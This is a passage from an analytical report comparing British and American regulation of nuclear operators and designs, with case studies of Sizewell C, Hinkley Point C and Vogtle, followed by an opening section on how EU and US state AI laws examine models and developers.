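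The evidence on staffing and competence was more mixed. The nuclear baseline contained about 160 roles, and the company had given some of their holders particular responsibility for overseeing contractors. A training spreadsheet listed the holders of 19 of these 35 oversight posts as competent. Inspectors interviewed staff who had plainly attended the course and could describe its content, but whom the spreadsheet listed as absent. The holders of five posts had passed the six-month limit for completing the training. Programme directors also used different rules to decide who should be responsible for overseeing contractors.

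To assess safety culture, inspectors interviewed five managers and technical leads, read induction material and watched staff open meetings with short safety messages. The interviewees knew the company's values and seemed free to challenge decisions. An EDF staff survey gave results well above a British benchmark, though satisfaction with workload was steadily falling. This is fairly weak evidence about culture, because the inspectors interviewed only five people, all in responsible positions, most of whom would know what an inspector hoped to hear.

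Inspectors had better evidence on whether the Sizewell company could challenge its own decisions. A licensee needs people outside the team that made a decision who can question it, and the company had an independent nuclear assurance team to do this. In serious cases the team's formal advice could include an instruction to stop work. Inspectors interviewed every member of the team and several managers who had received its advice, and reviewed examples of its work on subjects such as earthquakes and the break-up of a turbine. The managers said the advice had been useful.

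However, the head of the team, whose staff were supposed to challenge the company's readiness for a licence, was also the company's head of licensing and led the effort to obtain one. The company acknowledged the conflict and said it was looking for a permanent solution, which inspectors accepted for the time being.

### Shadow working

ONR expects an applicant to do *shadow working*, which means running itself as if it already held the licence. The applicant uses its procedures for real decisions, finds out which ones fail and corrects them, while inspectors sample the results. Shadow working should ideally last six to nine months before ONR finishes its assessment.

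The Sizewell company started shadow working in early January 2022. It set up a shadow version of the advisory nuclear safety committee that a licensee must have. On 18 January inspectors attended the first meeting of the group overseeing the company's intelligent customer work, and advised the group to be more strategic and give the board better assurance. ONR completed its assessment that May, so shadow working had lasted about five months at most, somewhat less than the guide recommends.

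Shadow working lets a regulator observe how people behave, which a company manual cannot show. But the staff know that inspectors are watching and that their employer's licence depends on what the inspectors see. They are also practising decisions that a company makes before it has a reactor. A good performance is a reason to let the company begin construction, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company would deal with a fault in an operating plant fifteen years later.

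### Why the company was rated red

By June 2022, ONR's inspectors thought most of the company's arrangements were adequate for the stage it had reached. The specialists on quality, culture and independent assurance each concluded that, in their own area, the company was ready to hold a licence. Yet the overall assessment was rated red, and its author advised the Chief Nuclear Inspector against granting the licence.

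The reason was an agreement between the company's shareholders. The investors, then EDF Energy Holdings and General Nuclear International, owned the applicant through a holding company, and the agreement gave that holding company control of key policies on safety and security. ONR reviewed the agreement in December 2021 and concluded that the holding company might have undue influence over the applicant's board.

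This arrangement would have separated control from liability. The law makes the licensee absolutely responsible for complying with its licence conditions. The holding company existed so that investors could protect their interests without taking on a licensee's legal obligations. If the holding company had chosen a poor safety policy, the licensee would have been responsible for a decision it did not control.

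The company accepted that the agreement was unsuitable for a licensee, but said it could not change it until the government decided whether to invest. In March 2022 it sent ONR seven commitments, including to appoint its safety director to the board, review the board's membership, take control of the key policies and transfer staff to its own employment. ONR was content with the plan, but still rated the company red because it had not yet gained control.

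The second obstacle was the land, which belonged to the EDF company that operates the neighbouring Sizewell B station. Nobody could say when the sale would be completed. ONR said in its *Progress update Sizewell C site licence* (July 2022) that it would reassess the application once the applicant had resolved both matters. The application stayed open, so the applicant did not have to start again.

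ONR said publicly that summer that the company's organisational capability was suitable for a licence apart from the outstanding matters, whereas its inspectors had written in their report that the company had not developed its capability sufficiently. Both statements rest on the same facts, but a developer or investor who read only one of them could have misjudged how close the company was to a licence.

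### What changed before the licence

The shareholders made an interim agreement in November 2022, when the government decided to invest. ONR reviewed it and concluded in February 2023 that the future licensee now controlled the key policies. The company acquired the land on 25 March 2024. ONR (2024) announced the licence in May. The licence took effect on 7 May 2024, according to ONR's *Sizewell C Site Licence* (2024), a response to a freedom of information request. The process had taken three years and ten months.

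During that time the government became the majority owner of the holding company, with EDF keeping a minority stake. ONR's *Proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024) considers whether a government without nuclear expertise should indirectly own most of a licensee. ONR accepted this, provided the licensee had a balanced and competent board and full control over safety and security. It pointed out that a state body owns all of Sellafield Ltd, the licensee of a large nuclear site. In 2022 ONR had objected to the owner's powers, not its identity.

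Inspectors looked only at the two obstacles and at anything that had changed since the earlier assessment. ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024) records that they observed three governance meetings, including a board meeting, and interviewed directors and managers. They also reviewed the company's assessment of its board's skills. The directors had largely assessed themselves, with the human resources director moderating the results, so the interviews were an important check.

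The company had not yet fully met one of the seven commitments, which was to employ its key staff directly. It had delayed this while it negotiated with investors. Its two managing directors became direct employees only in January 2024, and it aimed to transfer the rest of its core safety staff by April 2025. ONR accepted the progress and the plan. This was perhaps reasonable, because the staff were already working on the project under secondment agreements, but ONR treated this delay more leniently than a holding company's control of safety policy.

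A permanent agreement was also due to replace the interim one when investors made their final decision. ONR had seen drafts and was satisfied with their direction. It therefore granted the licence knowing that the agreement that had prompted its main objection would change again, and it planned to keep reviewing the new version.

BBC News' *Sizewell C in Suffolk granted nuclear site licence* reported that campaigners against the plant were "appalled" and believed that safety matters remained unresolved.

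The EPR had passed its British design assessment about a decade before the company's red rating, and two were already under construction at Hinkley Point. Neither fact could make up for the applicant's lack of control over its own safety policy. The case is less useful as evidence that a regulator can recognise a badly run company, because the decisive fault was written in a contract, where a careful reader could find it, and the shareholders removed it by writing another. The land might also have delayed the licence even if the first contract had been acceptable.

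### The American test of an applicant

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges the operator in the same decision that authorises the plant. Under 10 CFR 52.97, it may issue a combined licence only if it finds, among other things, that the applicant is "technically and financially qualified" for the activities the licence would authorise. A company that uses a certified design must still pass this test.

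NRC staff assess technical qualifications using their Standard Review Plan, a manual for reviewing reactor applications. They look at the applicant's management structure, the experience and qualifications required for important posts, the technical support available to the plant, and arrangements for training and quality assurance. ONR looks at much the same subjects. The NRC also examines and licenses the individual operators who work at a reactor's controls. In Britain, the licensee appoints such people under its own arrangements, which ONR inspects.

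The financial test has no close equivalent in ONR's own assessment. Under 10 CFR 50.33, applicants have long had to estimate the cost of construction and show where the money will come from. An applicant that is not a regulated electric utility must also estimate its operating costs for the first five years and identify the funds to cover them. Regulated utilities are exempt from this requirement because they can normally recover their costs through the prices that public authorities let them charge. A newly formed company must explain its legal and financial relationship with its owners, so NRC staff can see whether the owners have promised money and can provide it.

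Recent rule changes appear to leave the standard in place. The 2025 amendment to Part 52 dealt with design certifications, and Part 53 left the existing route open. An April 2026 rule changes when the NRC must hold a hearing, including for applications under Part 52.

NRC's *Unofficial Redline Rule Language for the Final Rule* (2026) shows the effect on a *limited work authorisation*, which lets a company begin certain construction work before it has its main permit or licence. A senior NRC official must still find the company technically qualified for that work. A presiding officer must also consider whether there are unresolved safety issues, but only if someone contests the application. If no one does, the staff's finding no longer gets a second, more public examination.

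The NRC can issue a limited authorisation without finding that the company is financially qualified. The company does the work entirely at its own risk, and the NRC will not count the money it has spent as a reason to grant the full licence. This rule is a useful protection against a company that tries to make refusal too expensive.

### When the plant stays and the operator changes

The judgement of an operator is much easier to isolate when an existing plant changes operator than when the regulator is also considering a new site and a plant that nobody has built. The reactor is the same and the regulator already has its safety case and operating record, so the main question is whether another organisation should run it.

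In the United States, the NRC must consent in writing before a licence passes to another company. Under 10 CFR 50.80, the proposed new holder submits the same information on its technical and financial qualifications that a first licence would require. The NRC approves the transfer if the company is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful. It does not need to decide again whether the reactor design is acceptable.

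In Britain, the new operator needs a replacement licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) looks at the same aspects of the organisation as it would for a new site, including the duties of directors, the relationship with any parent company and the core safety staff. It concentrates on what will change. If the new operator proposes to keep the existing staff and procedures, ONR already has much of the evidence it needs.

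A buyer that wants to reorganise the site immediately can expect more scrutiny, and perhaps a second form of shadow working, in which the existing licensee runs the buyer's proposed structure alongside its own while inspectors look for harmful effects. The changes must be completely reversible, so that the site can return to its proven arrangements if the new ones fail. ONR will not grant the replacement licence until it is satisfied with the trial.

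The cleaner test is limited because a new operator may qualify largely by keeping its predecessor's staff. ONR then learns that the buyer is sensible enough to leave a working organisation alone, but less about how the buyer would build its own workforce or behave when money is short.

Control of a licensed company can also pass to new people when its shares change hands, even though the company keeps its licence. Since 2017, British licensees have had to inform ONR about any transfer or creation of 5 per cent or more of their shares. If a new owner wants to change the arrangements on which ONR based the licence, the licensee must put the proposal through its process for managing organisational change and submit it to ONR where appropriate. The American rule is more formal and also covers indirect transfers of control, so the sale of a parent company can require the NRC's consent even if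 the licensee's name stays the same.

### Whether capability on paper predicts conduct

One objection to licensing operators is that a company can have excellent policies, qualified managers and a well-designed organisation chart, and still behave badly once licensed. Sizewell C gives this objection some support. In 2022 inspectors judged the company's quality arrangements sufficient for a licence, but the quality team then ran short of staff, which affected its planned work. By the time of the reassessment, ONR had raised formal issues about the state of the management system and the programme for auditing it.

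Inspectors raised three more issues about training and two about the company's oversight of contractors. The company resolved all seven before it received the licence. But if ONR had granted the licence in 2022, the quality team would have declined at a company that was already licensed. A finding that a company is capable can evidently become outdated within two years, even when little is happening on its site.

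Britain addresses this by giving ONR further decisions after licensing, so that it does not rely on one finding. A new licensee may not begin nuclear construction until ONR consents, and ONR can set further hold points during construction under licence condition 19. Condition 21 gives it similar powers during commissioning. A power station licensee needs consent to bring nuclear fuel to the site, and again before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. At each stage of construction, the licensee must consider whether its organisation is adequate for the next stage.

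Inspectors also visit between these stages to check how the licensee oversees suppliers, controls design changes and develops its staff. ONR can order the licensee to shut down an operation and can ultimately revoke its licence, though it rarely uses either power. The principles behind these judgements cover leadership and decision-making as well as engineering. They are being revised, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* says that ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026.

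I find that staged permission answers much of the objection because a power station's most serious hazards arrive late.

Before fuel arrives, a poor licensee can pour bad concrete or lose track of its suppliers, but it cannot cause a reactor accident. ONR therefore has several years to watch the company at work, and each stage gives it better evidence than the last.

The reply holds only if ONR is willing to stop a project. ONR uses its formal hold-point powers sparingly, and expects the licensee's own procedures to include points at which it can step in. Stopping also becomes more expensive as work proceeds. Before it granted the Sizewell C licence, ONR expected the company to place contracts worth billions of pounds for safety-related equipment and to build quickly.

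Under an American combined licence, the first judgement of the company matters more. The NRC finds the company qualified before construction. Before the company loads fuel and operates the reactor, the main finding the NRC must make is that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in the licence. If the company's management has deteriorated in the meantime, the NRC has to discover this through inspection and deal with it through enforcement.

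## Passing an approved design to its operator

The UK EPR is the only design to have gone from Generic Design Assessment (GDA) to construction, so the British example of a handover has to be Hinkley Point C. The licensee, NNB GenCo, received its site licence in November 2012, a few weeks before the regulators accepted the generic design. The Office for Nuclear Regulation consented to the first concrete with a nuclear safety role in March 2017 (ONR, 2017). Much of the wait was for commercial reasons, since EDF did not take its final investment decision until 2016.

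In November 2018, ONR gave a further consent for the first unit's nuclear island, the group of buildings that matters most for safety (ONR, 2018). *Consent granted for Hinkley nuclear island concrete* (World Nuclear News) lists these buildings as the reactor building, the fuel building and four electrical and safeguard divisions, all on one concrete slab.

### Building on the generic safety case

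The licensee uses the generic safety case as the foundation for a site-specific one, which it must have before nuclear construction starts.

NNB GenCo had to add a lot to the approved UK EPR design. During GDA, inspectors assessed the civil design of the nuclear island buildings but not the thickness of the slab beneath them, the foundations of other structures, or site-specific buildings such as the pump house. The company had to design these for the ground in Somerset and allow for the extreme air temperatures expected there over the station's life, including the effects of climate change.

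### Assessment Findings

*Assessment Findings* are matters that GDA leaves for the licensee to resolve. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance, inspectors generally raise a finding when the generic case is sufficient but they will need further evidence later. That evidence may depend on the site, how the licensee chooses to equip or organise itself, a manufacturer's detailed drawings, or tests that must wait until the plant is partly built.

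For example, ONR was concerned that water could drain out of the spent fuel pool through openings in its structure. It raised this as a GDA issue, which had to be settled before construction. EDF and AREVA proposed design changes that closed the issue. NNB GenCo then had to develop the proposals under Assessment Findings, and it added second barriers or removed openings.

The UK EPR left GDA with about 700 findings on safety and security. ONR's *Outstanding GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2020) reports that 383 were still open in December of that year. The number had fallen to 328 by August 2022 (ONR, *Hinkley Point C unresolved GDA*, 2022) and to 255 by 11 September 2024 (ONR, *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C*, 2024). More than a third were still open nearly twelve years after the design was accepted, and the licensee had been closing about three a month.

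The open findings are less serious than they seem. Each has a milestone, such as loading fuel, and many need evidence from commissioning tests. Some describe ordinary work that any builder of a nuclear plant would have to do anyway. ONR warns against using the number of open findings to measure how mature a design is, or comparing the numbers for different designs. A better measure is whether the licensee closes each finding before its milestone.

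The reactor pressure vessel is a steel container about 13 metres long, weighing almost 500 tonnes, that holds the reactor core. The safety case assumes it will not fail, because the plant could not keep the consequences within tolerable limits. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) records that 64 Assessment Findings were due for closure by the time the first vessel was installed. ONR had agreed to postpone 15 of them because the relevant work would take place later, and was satisfied that the licensee had closed the rest.

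Lifting the vessel into place mainly put workers and equipment at risk, and ONR says it would probably not have required formal consent for that risk alone. It required consent because earlier quality problems at the French factory, and irregular manufacturing records at a Japanese supplier of forgings, had raised doubts about whether the vessel matched its safety case. ONR also wanted to publish its reasons for confidence in the vessel.

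The licensee, NNB GenCo, had to satisfy itself first. Its internal nuclear regulator (a team that independently checks the company's decisions) agreed to the release of the hold point, and its nuclear safety committee considered the case in September 2024. Six technical points were still open from when the factory released the vessel. Inspectors accepted this because the remaining work would further confirm the vessel's integrity and the licensee would finish it before testing the plant at operating temperature.

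A regulator can agree to move a milestone, but it needs a good reason each time. Fifteen postponements out of 64 is a lot, but ONR estimated the original milestones before the project started, and a rule against changing them would have delayed the vessel to wait for evidence that did not yet exist.

### Understanding a design that somebody else created

The licensee's design authority has to decide whether evidence of this kind is good enough. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) sets out what inspectors expect of this group. It should be independent of the people who operate the plant, have a clear line to the board, and have the power to recommend that operations stop.

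Under the guide, the design authority should have a complete set of drawings and also know in detail why the design is as it is, including the research behind it and the assumptions its designers made. It should understand the calculations and be able to reproduce them if necessary. Without this knowledge, an engineer might remove a feature that seems redundant but that another part of the safety case depends on.

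Few new licensees could do all this themselves. A licensee may therefore rely on a *responsible designer*, often the vendor, for detailed knowledge of particular systems, under a contract that lets the licensee and ONR check the designer's competence. The design authority must then act as an intelligent customer, which means understanding the designer's results and their implications for the rest of the plant.

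Suppose a pump manufacturer delivers a casting that is slightly thinner than the specification allows. The manufacturer should report the difference, and the design authority decides whether to accept the part or have it reworked. The manufacturer may know more about pumps than the design authority, but it probably does not know what the safety case requires of this pump after an earthquake.

ONR also expects a plan in case a responsible designer disappears, for example through insolvency or a takeover. A power station may outlast the company that designed it by decades.

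### Changing the insulation at Hinkley Point C

During GDA, EDF and AREVA proposed insulating the main reactor components with a fibrous material. ONR worried that if a pipe broke, escaping coolant could tear fibres loose. The fibres could then clog the filters on the water intakes or reach the fuel, causing cooling that had worked at first to fail gradually.

The designers had done many tests but had not shown that fibre insulation kept the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Sizewell B, an older British station, already used metal foil insulation. The regulators still accepted the generic design in 2012 with the question unresolved.

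NNB GenCo later told ONR that it would use reflective metal insulation. It first planned to use it only in places, then decided to replace almost all the fibre inside the containment building. The metal took up more space, so engineers had to rearrange equipment. They also had to alter the filters, retest the pumps and reassess the mechanisms that move the control rods. The company submitted the formal change for ONR's agreement in 2020.

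The company had agreed its procedure for such changes before it had a licence. ONR's *Licence Condition Compliance Arrangements Intervention* (2013) describes four categories of change, based on consequences, complexity, novelty and effect on safety margins. The person proposing a change chooses its category. A trained manager in the proposing organisation can approve changes in the two lower categories.

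The design authority decides on changes in the two higher categories after an independent reviewer has checked them and an internal committee on design changes has considered them. The nuclear safety committee advises on changes in the highest category and is told about changes in the second-highest. The company sends ONR every change in the highest category and any others ONR asks for, and obtains ONR's agreement where the arrangements require it.

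The first step is the weak point, because the proposer's choice of category determines how much scrutiny the change receives. An engineer under schedule pressure has a reason to choose a low category. A regulator can reduce this problem by sampling changes in the lower categories as well. In June 2026, ONR inspectors spent two days at the company's offices examining how it controls design changes during installation and commissioning. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) reports that the changes they sampled were under control and rates the arrangements green, with minor improvements needed.

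When a design changes, ONR reconsiders its earlier acceptance only for the parts of the safety case that the change affects, directly or indirectly. For the insulation, that could mean reviewing the filters, pumps and control rods as well as the material itself.

A licensee may also need another regulator's permission. NNB GenCo's 2013 environmental permit assumed that the company would store spent fuel under water. When it decided to change the storage technology, it had to apply to vary the permit, as the Environment Agency's *Hinkley Point C permit decision on variation to permit EPRZP3690SY* explains.

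### What passes to an American licence applicant

An American company that uses a certified design takes over a federal rule, and has less freedom to decide what the rule covers. The AP1000, a Westinghouse design, is the only certified design that anyone has finished building in the United States. Its certification, in Appendix D to Part 52, sorts the design information into tiers:

- *Tier 1* is the information that the Commission certified. It contains the main design descriptions, the assumed site conditions, and the ITAAC (the tests and criteria for checking the finished plant).
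- *Tier 2* is much longer and describes one acceptable way of meeting Tier 1. The Commission approved this material but did not certify it.
- *Tier 2\** (spoken as "tier two star") is a marked part of Tier 2, including some structural dimensions and fuel limits, that a licensee may not change without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's prior approval. Some of these restrictions end once the plant has reached full power.

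The certification documents also list items that the licence applicant must complete, much like the Assessment Findings from GDA. These items include site-specific cooling systems, emergency plans, security and staff training. The applicant must compare the real site with the conditions the certification assumes. If the ground would shake harder in an earthquake than assumed, the applicant has to justify building there.

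An American applicant must deal with most items on its list before it gets a combined licence, because that licence covers both construction and operation. A British licensee, by contrast, can still have hundreds of findings open well into construction, because ONR has further permissions to give.

### The insulation change under American rules

To make the same insulation change at a plant with the AP1000's form of certification, a licensee would first check where the insulation appears in the certified documents. If the change conflicted with Tier 1, the licensee would need an exemption from the certification rule and a licence amendment. The NRC would consider whether special circumstances outweighed the loss of standardisation, and would refuse if the change significantly reduced safety. A change to Tier 2\* material would require a licence amendment.

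If the insulation appeared only in ordinary Tier 2 material, the licensee would apply a set of tests to the change. It would need an amendment if the change more than minimally increased the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment failure, created the possibility of a new type of accident, or altered a limit that protects the fuel or another barrier. It would also need an amendment if the change replaced an approved method of analysis. Further tests cover severe accidents.

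Replacing fibre with metal should put less debris into the water, so it might pass. The licensee could then approve the change itself, keep a written evaluation and include it in its regular reports to the NRC. Replacing metal with fibre would be much harder for the licensee to approve itself. Even the safer change could need an amendment if, for example, the engineers used a new method to show that the filters would work.

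| Type of change | Hinkley Point C, under the procedure agreed before licensing | A plant using the AP1000 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A trained manager in the organisation proposing it | The licensee, if the change passes the Tier 2 tests |
| More significant | The licensee's design authority, with ONR's agreement where required | The NRC, through a licence amendment |
| Affecting the basis of the approval | As above, and ONR may reassess the affected parts of the safety case | The NRC, through an exemption and a licence amendment for Tier 1 |
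| Meant for all later plants | ONR considers whether its acceptance of the generic design is still valid | The Commission, by amending the certification rule |

The American rules let a licensee work out in advance who must approve a change, but they can turn small construction details into legal questions. In 2012, NRC inspectors found that the steel reinforcement for the foundation slab at Vogtle, a site in Georgia, did not match the licensed design. The company obtained a licence amendment before it poured the concrete in March 2013. The NRC later issued more than a hundred amendments for each of the two new units there.

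The NRC reduced the effect on schedules by letting the company continue at its own risk while the agency considered an amendment, provided that the staff had no objection. If the NRC then refused the amendment, the company would have to restore the licensed design.

### Checking the plant against its licence

The licensee must complete the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) to show that it has built the plant described in its licence. For a pipe system, the test might be to raise the pressure above the normal level, and the acceptance criterion might be a report showing that the pipes held. The licensee tells the NRC when it has met each criterion, and NRC inspectors check a sample of the work. The licensee may not load fuel until the NRC has found that all the criteria are met.

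At least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, the NRC announces the plant's intended operation and invites the public to request a hearing. An opponent must show that the plant does not or will not meet one of the acceptance criteria, and how this would affect safety. Because the design approval is final, the opponent cannot argue more generally that the design is unsafe.

Vogtle 3 had 398 inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), and Vogtle 4 had 364. The NRC found that the acceptance criteria were met for Vogtle 3 in August 2022 and for Vogtle 4 in July 2023. The criteria were useful because the company knew years in advance what it would have to prove, but they could not replace ordinary inspection. During a special inspection at Vogtle 3 in 2021, NRC inspectors found that the company had failed to keep some safety-related electrical cables properly separated,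 which could have allowed a single fault to disable backup equipment.

Britain has no equivalent single list. At each hold point, ONR checks whether the licensee has resolved the relevant findings and has an adequate safety case. ONR can therefore ask about a problem that nobody foresaw when it accepted the design, but an American licensee is better protected against its regulator changing its mind late.

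### How many approved designs became power stations

By February 2022, ONR had accepted four designs: the UK EPR, the AP1000, the UK ABWR and the UK HPR1000. The UK HPR1000 was the most recent to complete GDA when the UK Government reported on its nuclear policy. Only the EPR has reached construction in Britain, with two units at Hinkley Point C, neither of which is operating. The *10th CNS UK national report* lists two more units, at Sizewell C, as licensed.

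The NRC had certified seven designs by January 2023, but companies have built only one of them in the United States, the AP1000, at Vogtle 3 and 4. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences under Part 52 for 14 reactors at eight sites, so having both an approved design and a qualified operator led to a working plant for only two of the 14.

These results are poor for anyone who hoped that early approval would produce a fleet of standard reactors, but they are weak evidence of how well the regulators did their work. Toshiba ended its plan to build AP1000s at Moorside in north-west England in 2018, and Hitachi withdrew from its ABWR project at Wylfa in Wales in 2020. Both companies had an accepted design but no workable way to pay for the station. In the United States, cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand made several licensed projects unattractive.

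Early approval removes one reason for an investor to hesitate, but not the others. Most of the work that regulators and vendors have put into these approvals has not yet led to any electricity generation in the countries that granted them. Some of the designs have been built abroad, including the AP1000 and the EPR, both in China.

### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

Two American projects, each for a pair of AP1000 reactors with the same certified design, come close to a natural experiment. The NRC licensed Vogtle 3 and 4 on 10 February 2012 and V.C. Summer 2 and 3, in South Carolina, on 30 March. To avoid repeating its work, the NRC had examined matters common to the AP1000 applications in one reference application, eventually Vogtle's, and applied the conclusions to Summer. It had also found both companies technically and financially qualified.

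Design approval and operator licensing overlapped more than the rules suggest. Westinghouse revised the AP1000 after its first certification in 2006, and the NRC was still reviewing the amended design when the applicants sought their licences in 2008. It approved that design only at the end of December 2011, about six weeks before it licensed Vogtle.

Both projects then fell far behind. Contractors struggled to make prefabricated modules to the required quality, and engineers were still finishing parts of the design during construction. Bechtel, an engineering company that the Summer owners hired to review their project, found that builders often could not build what the drawings showed. It also judged the owners' oversight too weak to correct problems with cost and schedule in time. When the NRC certified the design as safe, it had not assessed how easy the reactor would be to build.

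Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, which ended the owners' contractual protection against rising costs. On 31 July 2017, the Summer owners abandoned their reactors after spending about $9 billion. Two former executives of the main owner's parent company later pleaded guilty to fraud over what they had said about the project's progress.

The Vogtle owners continued with the project. Southern Nuclear, which already operated several reactors, took over management of the site from Westinghouse, which kept supplying engineering and access to the design. The project had federal loan guarantees, and Georgia's utility regulator allowed it to proceed. Unit 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023 and unit 4 in April 2024, about seven years late. The two units cost more than $30 billion, compared with early estimates of around $14 billion.

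Both projects used the same design, so the design cannot explain why only one was finished. Having an operator that could take over from a failing vendor may have helped, which would support ONR's insistence on an intelligent customer and a plan for losing the responsible designer. But the loan guarantees and the decision in Georgia may have mattered just as much, and two projects are too few to separate these causes.

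The comparison also doesn't show whether separate approval makes reactors safer, because the Summer project failed during construction, before any nuclear fuel was loaded. Both sites used the same vendor, Westinghouse, and its problems hit them at once, which makes it harder to tell a weakness of the licensing system from a weakness of one company.

The two cases establish only that the NRC can find two organisations qualified on much the same evidence and one can still fail to build its plant. Passing the NRC's financial test at the start does not predict whether a company will oversee its contractors properly or report its difficulties honestly five years later.

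### British applicants that skip GDA

Some British companies have decided that a separate design approval is not worth seeking. ONR acknowledges that it has historically assumed in its guidance that a GDA would be completed before a site licence application, and that some organisations now apply without doing any GDA. A developer that has chosen its reactor and has one site in mind would gain little from a generic approval that it would not get from the licence process.

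A designer that stops after Step 2 can continue towards licensing at a particular site while receiving further advice. Under the common assessment that the regulators are introducing for both routes, the licence applicant will still have to supply the Step 3 information before nuclear construction.

The environmental permit complicates this because applicants for an operational permit currently need information equivalent to Step 3 when they apply. A company that wants its licence and permit together may therefore have to finish much of the detailed work early anyway.

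A company that skips GDA gives up a finding that another operator could later use. That matters little to the company but more to a government that wants a fleet of reactors. The regulators say they will make it easier to reuse judgements and evidence from one stage in later assessments. If they succeed, the first site assessment of a design could partly replace a generic approval, though they would have to work out which conclusions depended on that site.

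### What early approval saved, and what it left

The strongest British evidence for assessing a design early comes from the EPR's control systems. The original design relied on two computer systems built on technology from the same company, so one hidden software fault might have disabled both. ONR and the French and Finnish regulators objected. During GDA, EDF and AREVA added a hard-wired backup system with no software. According to ONR (2024), which reviewed its own influence on the design, the overall arrangement has stayed largely stable since 2012. The project could therefore plan for that arrangement before construction began.

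*Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process*, by Jones, Moscrop and colleagues, identifies another recurrent weakness in the designs that vendors brought to GDA. The designs often did not account for the failure of a shared support system, such as the power supply or ventilation. Jones and colleagues worked for ONR, so they were describing their own criticisms, but experience at Hinkley Point C supports those criticisms.

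GDA identified the ventilation problem at Hinkley but did not solve it. EDF and AREVA had not shown that the reactor could tolerate losing the ventilation that keeps its safety equipment from overheating. NNB GenCo set up a task force in 2015, three years after the design was accepted. It added backup equipment, redesigned parts of the buildings and put an extra floor on two of them. Years of redesign can still follow an early approval that leaves a question like this to the licensee.

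EDF has blamed British requirements for much more. The BBC's *Hinkley C* reports that the project's managing director wrote in a letter of 7,000 substantial design changes, 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. ONR could not trace the 7,000, but believes that about 5,000 came from the basic design work between 2014 and 2018 and the rest from the detailed design in 2019. The company classed only 7 per cent of changes in the detailed phase as having a significant impact, a class that includes changes that were merely expensive. EDF and AREVA had proposed 82 changes during GDA.

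The dispute over concrete is similar. ONR estimates that changes agreed in GDA added less than 5 per cent to the concrete and steel in the main civil works. In its *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024), ONR also points out that French requirements are broadly similar. ONR had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and EDF had one in blaming its regulator for an overspend. ONR's estimate is more detailed, but neither side has published a like-for-like comparison with the French plant the design was based on.

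ONR concedes that the changes took more effort than EDF and AREVA had estimated during GDA. The two companies could have argued that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but they never did, even as the cost became clearer. Approving designs early is difficult in this respect, because a vendor can accept a safety improvement before anyone knows what it will cost to build, and the licensee has to pay for it later.

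Nobody has built an EPR reactor in Britain without Generic Design Assessment, so how much money the assessment saved is unknown. The clearest saving at Hinkley Point C so far has come from repeating work on the same site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulator streamline approvals process for Hinkley Point C Unit 2 reactor installation* (2026) reports that the regulator approved installation of the second reactor vessel much faster than the first, using a more flexible form of permission. By then, the same licensee had already installed the first vessel.

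## What AI laws and proposals examine: the model, the developer or both

No frontier AI law passed by the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. These laws mostly make developers describe their precautions and report on their models. Bills now before the US Congress would go further. In June 2026 the US government blocked one company's models and delayed another's, although Congress had passed no AI licensing law.

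An AI rule can require either *disclosure*, which leaves the release decision with the developer, or *prior permission*, which gives it to someone else. Either kind of rule can examine the model, the developer or both.

### The European Union's two documents

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on its model information about it, and publish a summary of the training data.

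Heavier duties apply to models that pose *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such a risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing). The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

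A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter writes two main documents:

- The *Safety and Security Framework* describes how the developer manages risk across all its models. It covers when the developer will run evaluations, how much risk it will accept, what it will do if a model becomes more dangerous, and who in the company is responsible.
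- The *Model Report* applies the framework to one model. It gives the evaluation results and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

The framework resembles a nuclear licensee's management arrangements, and the Model Report resembles a safety case. The developer sends both to the Commission's AI Office but can release the model without waiting for the office to accept the report. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, so its strongest powers are most likely to matter after release.

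The Model Report also depends heavily on the framework, because the developer judges the model against risk limits it chose itself. A lenient framework makes a reassuring report easier to write. A regulator that wanted to rely on the report would first have to judge the framework.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, similarly has some requirements for the developer as a whole and others for each model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The report summarises the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Smaller companies that train models of this size must publish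 a simpler report but don't need a framework.

SB 53 also covers some models that the public cannot use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, but no official approves the framework or the model.

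New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and adds registration with the state. Registration identifies the companies but does not assess their competence. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, when outside auditors will check whether a developer's practice matches its documents.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company could publish a poor framework, follow it and pass an audit that checks whether it did.

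In September 2026 California enacted two laws on checking AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state certify AI systems against safety standards, and would have given participating developers some protection in lawsuits. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Both bills changed before they passed, so the early versions are a better guide to their purpose than to the duties now in law.

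AB 1405 addresses whether private auditors are trustworthy, rather than examining the model or the developer. Nuclear regulators mostly avoid this problem by employing their own inspectors.

### The White House accord

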